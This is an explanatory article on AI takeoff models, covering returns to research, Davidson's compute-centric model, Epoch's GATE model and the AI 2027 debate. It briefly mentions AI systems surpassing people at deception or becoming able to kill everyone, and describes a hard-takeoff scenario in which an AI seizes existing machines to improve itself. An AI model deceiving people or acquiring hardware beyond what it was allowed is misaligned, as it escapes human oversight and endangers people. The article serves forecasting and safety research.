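# Research automation in AI takeoff models and in the AI 2027 forecast

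## Why takeoff models turn on the automation of AI research

AI takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do AI research. Research automation means having AI do this work, which consists of writing code, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Takeoff is the period between AI automating much of this work and AI far surpassing humans, and the models are meant to estimate whether it would last months, years or decades. Economists and forecasters have published several such models since 2023. The best known underlie AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass people at nearly everything, all within about three years.

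In most of these models, researchers find a better way to train AI systems, a company uses it to build a more capable system, and that system does part of the next round of research. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that writers use the term differently. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI progress, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without humans.

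In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement has already happened, so that sense of the term is of little use for forecasting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the term with "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Nobody disputes that the feedback loop exists, but its strength is an open question.

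### Software and hardware

AI systems become more capable when companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and when better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Modellers measure progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms alone cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

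Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute in a year when algorithmic efficiency also doubles, its effective compute quadruples.

AI could in principle speed up both kinds of progress, but modellers put software first because that loop closes sooner. A better chip design has to pass through testing and into a factory, the factory has to turn it out in volume, and somebody has to build and power the data centres that house it. All this takes years. A better training algorithm is a piece of text, and a company can copy it to every machine it owns on the day it works. (The next large model still takes weeks or months to train, so even the software loop has some delay in it.)

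Software progress could also accelerate without new hardware if AI systems can keep improving the algorithms that run on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower.

### From Good's conjecture to growth economics

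The idea is older than any of the models. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, proposed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

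The last step does not follow, because a machine may well design a better successor even if each improvement is smaller than the last or takes longer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

He illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons,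 which fission releases immediately, had been enough on their own to bring k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons carries over fairly well to software and hardware, though Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from analogy. In his "hard takeoff" scenario, which corresponds to prompt neutrons, an AI reinvests its gains at once by rewriting its code or getting hold of existing machines, without waiting for new chip factories. In his "fizzle" scenario, exponentially growing investment produces only linear gains and progress peters out. In his "combustion" scenario, which he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system matters much.

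Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for something closer to the gradual picture. He said that a somewhat worse AI nearly always precedes a very good one and would have almost as large an effect on the world, so the economy should double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Self-improvement would also begin early, with weaker systems improving themselves slowly. Yudkowsky answered that being close to a threshold may matter little, since the nearly critical nuclear pile preceded the critical one by about an hour. Their underlying disagreement was about how much AI improves with additional research effort. Neither could determine this from data, because AI systems did almost no AI research at the time.

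Economists had been fitting such a curve to human research since the 1990s. In the growth models of the time, a constant number of researchers produced constant growth, and more researchers produced faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that data from industrialised countries contradict this. He proposed a version in which long-run growth depends on population growth, because only a growing population can keep supplying more researchers.

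Later evidence fits his version. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose steeply while output per researcher fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

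If steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce, then the number of humans limits how much progress they can make. AI systems that do this research don't face the same limit, because their work improves the technology, and those improvements let a company run more of them.

### The growth law and its three regimes

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting Jones's equation to data, for software as well as for whole economies. Applied to AI research, the equation is:

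dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves. The equation omits a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, which is the percentage by which the pace of progress changes when effort rises by one per cent. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, typically because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises.

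Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. If A doubles while the research workforce stays the same size, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 71 per cent of its previous value. To keep the growth rate constant, the workforce has to expand by a factor of 2^(β/λ).

The ratio λ/β, written r, is the return to research. The workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of A, which is 1.41 at r = 2, 2 at r = 1, and 2.38 at r = 0.8. Equivalently, r is usually defined as the number of doublings of A that each doubling of cumulative effort produces when effort grows exponentially.

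As long as humans do the research, any positive r allows steady exponential progress if the number of researchers also grows exponentially. A low r only makes the hiring more expensive.

Suppose research is fully automated, so that AI systems supply all of the research effort R, and the stock of chips is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, whether a company uses the gain to run more copies or better ones, so R doubles too. Steady growth requires R to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles. At r = 2 that factor is about 1.4, so a doubling of R is more than enough and progress speeds up. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 2.4, so progress slows.

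The algebra gives the same answer. Putting A in place of R turns the growth rate into A^(λ−β), which equals A^(β(r−1)), and this leaves three regimes:

- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the acceleration fades.

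Each doubling takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for β = 0.5, assuming, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes one year. Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
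| 1.2 | 0.93 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 22 months | 13.9 years |

When r is above 1, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is 3.4 years at r = 2 and about 15 years at r = 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. No real process does that, so the equation can hold only for a limited time, and perhaps only briefly. Their example is a training process with two necessary parts, each accounting for half the compute cost. If AI can improve only one part, then even eliminating that part's cost would only double overall efficiency, and no further gains would follow. They call such an episode a "growth spurt".

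The value of r determines whether doublings get faster or slower, but only partly determines how quickly that happens. With r still at 2 and β at 0.25 instead of 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, which is a much gentler acceleration. When r is near 1, acceleration and slowdown are hard to tell apart at first. Under the table's assumptions, three doublings take 2.8 years at r = 1.2 and 3.2 years at r = 0.8. With noisy data, a forecaster could easily see several doublings before knowing whether r was above or below 1.

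Full automation of AI research completes the loop, but progress still slows if r is below 1, so an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed. The research organisation Forethought estimated r for AI software in 2025, and its figures fall on both sides of 1.

The derivation also makes a strong assumption, that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues split this relationship into two elasticities: how much AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. Acceleration requires the product of r and these two elasticities to exceed 1. The simple rule, r above 1, is the special case where the two elasticities multiply to 1, which is not guaranteed. Research also uses experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than for the final training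 run. On fixed hardware, experiment compute does not grow just because the AI researchers improve.

### Why AI research differs from other uses of AI

Takeoff models focus on the automation of AI research because it increases the rate at which AI itself improves. If AI doubles what AI researchers get done, every later AI system arrives sooner, including those that will do other work such as accounting, and those systems speed up the research that follows. Accounting, medicine and manufacturing are together far larger activities than AI research, but using AI in them raises their output rather than the rate of AI progress.

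Trammell and Korinek (2023) divide their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, between models where AI produces more output and models where it produces more knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gives the mathematics behind this split and compares full automation of goods production with full automation of research.

Once machines perform every task in producing goods, output equals the level of technology, A, times the stock of capital, and it grows at the rate g + sA − δ. Here g is the rate at which technology improves, s reflects the share of output that people save and reinvest, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. As A rises, growth rises without limit, although it stays finite at every date. Automating ordinary work therefore has a large effect on growth in these equations, but g is set outside the model, so the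 machines do not speed up technological progress.

When machines produce the ideas instead, A feeds back on itself. Aghion and colleagues model idea production as capital times A^φ and show that if φ is above zero, income becomes infinite at a definite date. Their φ corresponds to 1 − β in the growth law, with λ equal to 1, so φ > 0 is the same condition as r > 1 in the simplified version where A also stands in for capital.

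Both results assume that machines do everything. Before that point, much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as machines or experiment compute, can replace another, such as human researchers. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits overall output. Aghion and colleagues find that automating a larger but fixed share of research tasks then raises the level of technology once but does not change long-run growth, as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year, growth settles at a higher rate because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it does not explode.

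At an elasticity of exactly 1, automating half the tasks in production and half in research is enough for an explosion in one of their examples, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. They treat values below 1 as the natural case, because above 1 researchers are not essential and accumulating ordinary capital would produce explosive growth with no AI at all. That is a sensible reason for a model of the whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI laboratories, where nobody has yet seen what happens when the human share of the work approaches zero.

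### What has to be measured

Research automation dominates takeoff models because of how their equations are written. This is a reason to study it, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in the world. Aghion and colleagues raise objections to their own cases where growth becomes explosive. Good ideas may run out, however clever the AI searching for them. An AI might, however, avoid one cause of the slowdown in human research, which is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Growth may also be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Computers, for example, have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

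That second objection is more about the effects of AI progress than the progress itself. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy lags. The research loop could then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

Measuring r directly is hard. For software, Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of researchers leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may come from added computing power. There is also more than one way to count researchers. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow far faster than the second. Their most discouraging finding is that in many practical cases, no measure of research input explains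 the data significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect. That assumption is implausible, but there is too little data to reject it, so estimates of r are uncertain too.

Forecasters therefore also track quantities closer to the AI systems. The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it; at a multiplier of 3, a year's worth of progress takes four months. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. An AI system might have a time horizon of a week on programming tasks and still have a low progress multiplier, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. According to the METR note, how much a rise in capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress is the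 most uncertain relationship in the loop.

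## Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of human cognitive work to automating all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI coded his model and ran the simulations. Readers can enter their own parameter values on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

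Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and ends when it could readily automate 100 per cent. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting a workplace to the AI would be profitable and take less than a year. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker replaced. He concedes that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

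The length of takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the stronger AI takes to train than the weaker one, and the speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training runs grows.

### How far AI has to go

Davidson took his end point from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors, which estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. Forecasters had long made similar comparisons with the brain, without much success. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

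A common median estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations per second, but the amount of compute needed for training remains very uncertain. It depends heavily on how long an AI has to work on a problem before it becomes clear whether a change to the system helped. If that takes a month instead of ten seconds, training needs about 100,000 times as much compute.

Cotra's median estimate was that training AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold would take 10^35 FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 2020 algorithms. Davidson raised this to 10^36 in his full *Takeoff speeds report* because automating every cognitive task is harder. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so effective compute had to grow roughly 300-billion-fold.

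His best guess for the gap between 20 and 100 per cent automation was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
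- People with 10 per cent larger brains score about five IQ points higher. Extrapolated "heroically", in his word, a brain ten times the size would gain 120 points, and the gap would be only one or two orders of magnitude.
- If simple tasks need only short-feedback training and the hardest need the long kind, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.
- Automating part of a job is often awkward in practice. AI that is good enough to be worth the trouble may already be close to doing the whole job, which makes the gap smaller.

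### How fast human investment closes the gap

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of spending on the run, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson expected investors to "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run would triple each year until it reached a cap, and world spending on chips would double about every three years.

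Davidson used the growth law from the previous section for both hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative research spending gave about five doublings in operations per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings in algorithmic efficiency. He had halved the second figure from the 2.5 he found in data on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet, and he followed Cotra in assuming slower progress towards something nobody had yet built. Using 2.5 would have brought full automation forward by about three years.

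In a simple version of the calculation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and crosses the gap in eight years. In the full model, which includes more delays and bottlenecks, the crossing takes about 12 years. Neither estimate includes any work done by AI.

### How partial automation speeds up research

AI can speed up research well before it can do every research task. Davidson divides research into many tasks that substitute for one another imperfectly, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

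Suppose 100 researchers split their time evenly over ten equally important tasks, which puts ten people on each. AI then takes over five of the tasks. The researchers move to the other five, 20 to a task, and the company runs enough AI to match 20 people on each automated task, so research output doubles.

The company then runs ten times as much AI. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, output would be 11 times the original level. Under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, output is about 4.6 times the original level, and adding more AI cannot raise it above eight times, because people still do half the tasks.

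Automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ), where ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. Davidson chose ρ = −0.5 based on evidence he called weakly relevant. With that value, the upper bound's exponent is 3 and the elasticity of substitution is two-thirds. Aghion and colleagues treated an elasticity below 1 as the natural case.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
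|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. These gains are immediate and shrink as the easier discoveries run out. The full model also reserves some research tasks for equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, that equipment is the compute used for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

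In the model, AI labour raises algorithmic efficiency through software research, operations per dollar through hardware research, and output in the wider economy. Higher output leaves more money for training runs. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses it to determine how many tasks AI can perform, and adds that labour to all three areas. This makes the next training run larger, and the cycle repeats.

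### Takeoff with automation switched off

Davidson's best-guess takeoff falls from about 12 years to about five when the model includes automation. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of research automation, because the 12-year figure excludes AI automation from the whole economy, not just from research.

The order in which the effects appear suggests that research matters more. In a version of the model without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to software and hardware progress becomes significant compared with rising human investment when AI does about 25 per cent of tasks. Its contribution to spending on training becomes significant only at about 45 per cent.

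Many of Davidson's simulations assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which lets AI start speeding up its own development early. Allowing for this possibility shortens the median takeoff from about four years to three.

Davidson also varied each parameter from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap. The next four parameters concern research: how much effort researchers waste when more of them work in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier research is to automate than other work, and how much the unautomated tasks slow research down. Research automation more than halves the length of takeoff if it accounts for most of the difference between 12 and five years, but in this model the length depends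 even more on the first two parameters. For instance, a takeoff of under a year usually requires a small gap that companies can cross largely by buying more chips.

### The forecasts, and what newer data do to them

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with parameters drawn from Davidson's ranges. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of runs lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years. For research tasks alone the median was longer, 4.3 years, because AI starts on them sooner. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* tables, the median date for AI being able to do 20 per cent of research tasks is late 2036, more than a year before it can do 20 per cent of tasks in the whole economy. The median dates for full automation of research and of the whole economy are both in 2043, within months of each other.

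Davidson adjusted these results to reach his own estimates. He raised the probability of a takeoff under one year by about ten percentage points, to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, and lengthened takeoff in general by about 30 per cent because the model leaves out practical delays. His median was three years for the economy and five for AI research, with a one-in-ten chance that the economy would take 20 years or more.

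The model's predicted dates have held up much worse than its takeoff lengths. *Takeoff speeds update*, a re-run of the model after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came out, takes 2040 as the original date for full automation and makes two changes.

The first is faster growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's data showed it rising about 12-fold a year in leading models, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. This change alone moves full automation to late 2034.

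The second change anchors the compute requirement to existing AI systems instead of the brain. The re-run assumes that systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks and estimates their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. If going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than Davidson assumed. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. Across cautious and aggressive scenarios, the dates range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

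The growth data are fairly solid, but the 2.5 per cent figure is a judgement based on benchmark scores and interviews with researchers. According to the re-run, a true figure of 0.25 or 15 per cent would shift the dates substantially. With a date more than a decade earlier, takeoff still lasts two to three years, and overall progress barely speeds up until AI does more than 80 per cent of the research.

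### What follows full automation

Davidson treated the period after full automation separately. In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he called a software-only singularity, at 65 per cent.

Davidson first estimated r, the return to research, for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run a system at a given ImageNet score fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19 per cent a year. These figures give an r of 2.9. He lowered it to 2.2 because effort on ImageNet had probably grown faster than the field, then to 1.7 because researchers before 2012 had little reason to reduce compute use, so some of the gain could not be repeated. He finally lowered it to 1.1 because returns should worsen as software approaches its physical limits.

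An r of 1.1 is barely above the threshold for acceleration, and he put the chance of a singularity from efficiency gains alone at about 50 per cent. But AI systems could also design more capable successors, not just cheaper ones, and he expected this to matter more. One very rough estimate that included such gains still left r at about 2.5 after similar reductions. This raised the probability to 85 per cent. The possibility that a fixed stock of chips would hold back experiments and training brought it down to 65. (Davidson returned to these estimates at Forethought in 2025.)

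His median guess was that the acceleration, if it happened, would last for two to three orders of magnitude of improvement. An improvement of 2.5 orders of magnitude would let the same chips do about 300 times as much useful cognitive work. He expected AI far beyond human professionals within a year of full automation, even if r was below 1, because so many AI researchers could start work at once. In one of his more cautious examples, 100 million of them double algorithmic efficiency within about a month.

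Still, he did not think a very abrupt takeoff would begin at this stage. With any diminishing returns, each doubling takes more than half as long as the last, so progress speeds up gradually unless some other input, such as compute, also jumps. He thought a quick move from partial to full automation was a more likely cause of an abrupt takeoff.

### Limits, criticisms and replies

The model measures AI by the share of tasks it can do, the compute behind it and its effect on output. These measures leave out many milestones that matter for safety, and Davidson says the model cannot predict when AI will understand its own situation, surpass people at deception, or become able to kill everyone. The model also forecasts what AI could do if firms adopted it, so the actual economic effects may come later.

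One objection is that progress might not be smooth, as in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile that went from inert to critical with a very small change. Davidson replied that this shows only that a sudden transition is logically possible. He added that arguments about the large returns to better minds do not establish how long AI takes to get from slightly useful to fully able at research, and are compatible with a takeoff of one year or of 30. He put the probability of a substantial jump around human level at about 6 per cent. He started from a survey in which 20 of 38 technological trends had shown large jumps, then cut the figure sharply because the surveyors had sought out jumps and because general intelligence is so broad.

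Another argument for a slower takeoff is that AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and draughts, so it seems doubtful that it will do so for most paid work in under ten years. Davidson replied that investment in AI for those games grew more slowly, that AI was not helping to build its successors, and that the range from paid professional to champion is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion. He still considered the question unresolved.

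Kannegieter gives five further arguments for later dates than Davidson's, in a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish. Davidson also lists several omissions from his model that could slow takeoff, including the time needed to collect training data and to deploy new systems. He expected the deployment delay to be short in AI research, which has no customers to win over and fewer regulations to satisfy.

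The model's weakest technical part is the curve that converts effective compute into a share of tasks automated. Davidson shaped it partly for convenience, so that AI passes quickly through the early stages of automation and slowly through the later ones, and he expected the true relationship to differ. *Takeoff speeds update* argues for a smoother curve but finds that it changes the results little. Oddly, raising the compute needed for both 20 and 100 per cent automation can make the model reach 6 per cent automation sooner. Investment starts to rise rapidly at that point, so assuming that automation is harder can make the rise come earlier.

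## Epoch's GATE model and the case for broad automation over research

Epoch AI, which had run the simulations for Davidson's report, released its own model in March 2025. *GATE* (2025) combines the technical side of AI development with a standard economic model of saving and investment. It keeps much of Davidson's framework but leaves out the direct link from better AI software to more AI research labour, which makes takeoff slower. In an essay for Epoch's newsletter the same year, two researchers argued more broadly that AI will matter mainly because it does ordinary work.

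### How money becomes AI capability

GATE has a hypothetical planner instead of competing companies. Each year, the planner divides world output, about $110 trillion at the start, between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner aims to make people's consumption over time as valuable to them as possible.

Spending on chips, hardware research and software research raises effective compute. Better hardware designs improve only new chips, while better software also improves those already in use. About 30 per cent of the chip stock wears out each year, and replacing or expanding it quickly is disproportionately expensive, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

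The planner then splits the effective compute between training AI and running it. A larger training run lets AI do more kinds of task, and more running compute supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. One can partly replace the other. At the default settings, 100 times as much running compute makes up for a training run ten times smaller, and no amount of running compute can make up for a training run more than about 300 times smaller. Digital workers add to world output, which gives the planner more to invest.

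GATE's automation curve is close to Davidson's. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure from the Bio Anchors report, which Davidson also used. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start, and the share begins to rise at about six orders of magnitude less compute than full automation requires. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, slightly below Davidson's two-thirds.

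### Why better software does not become research labour

GATE's equation for software progress, leaving aside a ceiling on total gains, is:

growth rate of S = θ × I^0.14 / S^0.32

S is software efficiency, I is annual spending on software research in dollars, and θ is a constant. This is the growth law from the first section with dollars in place of research effort. Erdil and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.4 for human labour from the chess program Stockfish. To get the exponent on spending, GATE multiplies this by 0.35, because extra money buys less than proportionally more labour. The return to research is therefore 1.25 if effort is measured in labour, but only 0.44 if it is measured in dollars.

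In Davidson's model, better software lets the same chips do more research. In GATE, it lets them do more of the world's paid work, and research benefits only if the planner spends some of the extra output on it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), two of AI 2027's authors, attribute GATE's slower takeoff to this difference and prefer Davidson's choice.

To keep software efficiency growing at a constant rate, spending has to rise almost fivefold with each doubling. GATE starts with spending of $5 billion a year and about one doubling a year. After four doublings, keeping up that pace would cost about $2.8 trillion a year.

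The table compares three cases using GATE's exponents. In all three, AI can do every task, the stocks of chips and ordinary capital are fixed, software efficiency has no ceiling, and its first doubling takes a year. In the middle case, the planner spends a constant share of output on research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of digital workers, which raises output, and therefore research spending, by about 57 per cent.

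| Research input when software efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI research labour doubles | 0.95 | 8 years |
| Spending rises with output | 1.17 | 23 years |
| Spending stays the same | 1.25 | 33 years |

Software progress speeds up only in the first case, which GATE excludes. Growth in GATE can still accelerate, but only if the planner builds more chips and other capital.

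The paper argues for using dollars because they are simpler than separate counts of human and AI labour, and more relevant as research becomes less dependent on people. The second reason is weak. If AI systems do the research, each software improvement makes research labour cheaper, so a dollar should buy more of it. But in GATE's equation, a dollar buys the same research effort every year.

### The 2034 date

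With median parameters, GATE predicts that all tasks will be automated in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That is six years earlier than the original date from Davidson's model, even though takeoff is slower in GATE.

Some of this is probably due to the planner. It knows in advance how automation will unfold, and it counts every benefit of research, including those a private company could not profit from. The paper warns that these assumptions could bias the results substantially towards faster progress. GATE has one optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research, by a factor of eight by default, and another that makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible. GATE also omits any shortage of training data, which could make its dates too early.

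GATE also leaves out a source of faster growth by holding productivity outside AI constant, so AI in the model cannot speed up research in fields such as medicine or materials. Allowing this would produce explosive growth under many parameter values, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle. The 2034 date is best read as what a well-informed and well-coordinated world could achieve if the brain-based compute requirement is right.

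### The ceiling on software gains

By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this cap far too low, and note that the default in Davidson's model is 10^12.

The ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it. GATE reduces the growth rate in proportion to the share of the distance to the ceiling that software has already covered, measured in orders of magnitude. With a ceiling of 10,000, software that is 100 times better has covered half the distance, so it grows at half the rate it otherwise would. With a ceiling of 10^12, the same improvement lowers the growth rate by only a sixth.

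*GATE* gives three rough ways of estimating the limit, with very different results:

- A theoretical minimum for the size of an image-recognition system implies that training could take about 10^11 FLOP. A leading system used 4 × 10^21, so there may be about ten orders of magnitude to gain.
- A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. That is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's estimate for training AI that can do everything.
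- Algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and another four seem more likely than not.

The default matches the lowest of these, and the paper's plausible range, from 50 to 10^8, excludes the other two. The last estimate is a guess about how far the trend will probably continue, so it is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore have a good case, based on GATE's own evidence, that 10,000 is too low.

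Their preferred figure of 12 orders of magnitude is also uncertain, because it depends on Davidson's very high compute requirement. With the 2 × 10^32 FLOP used in the later re-run of his model, the gap between AI and the brain shrinks to about eight orders of magnitude.

The choice has large consequences because, at GATE's default settings, software can supply at most four of the six orders of magnitude between the first rise in automation and full automation. The rest has to come from more chips or from giving training a larger share of them.

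### The economic value of research

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter. Posts in the newsletter give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily share. Erdil and Barnett make one claim about where AI's economic value will come from and another about what will set the speed of AI progress. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

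To assess the value of research, they start from American growth statistics. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and roughly the same to public research, together about a fifth of the total. Capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per hour worked, accounts for about half. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

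The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, which supports the same conclusion. Companies also fail to capture much of the benefit of their own research, which weakens their incentive to use AI for it. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI able to do any job would create most of its value outside research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this may well be true, but reply that automated research would still unlock huge capabilities in a short time. The concession does little to weaken their argument, because the one-fifth figure is an average over human research on everything from drugs to aircraft and doesn't measure how much AI research speeds up AI.

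The figure may also understate the value of research, because growth statistics count the output of machines as capital's contribution, even though someone had to invent the machines first. Erdil and Barnett reasonably reply that even if research explains all growth in productivity beyond what extra labour and capital provide, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, a one per cent rise in research spending raises output by about 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the same rise in labour. Their argument about economic value holds up fairly well.

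### The speed of AI progress

Erdil and Barnett accept that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They think it probably isn't the only input, because research also needs data from experiments, and experiments need compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise this position as the claim that r is near or below 1, or soon falls below 1, once experiment compute and data are counted. Erdil and Barnett's essay gives no figure for r.

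It instead gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, the explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. For example, if labour and experiments count equally at the start, even unlimited labour could raise research output only about fivefold without more experiment compute.

They add that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades without any dramatic acceleration in science. This is weak evidence, because Davidson's model also predicts small gains at first.

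Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that r is much higher, at about 4. They argue that the usual estimates, which measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, miss the value of capabilities that older algorithms could not reach with any practical amount of compute. But their figure depends on a guess that humans alone would need ten years of research to reach an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and another five to match the best. If the second step took ten years instead, r would be about 2.3, which is still well above 1.

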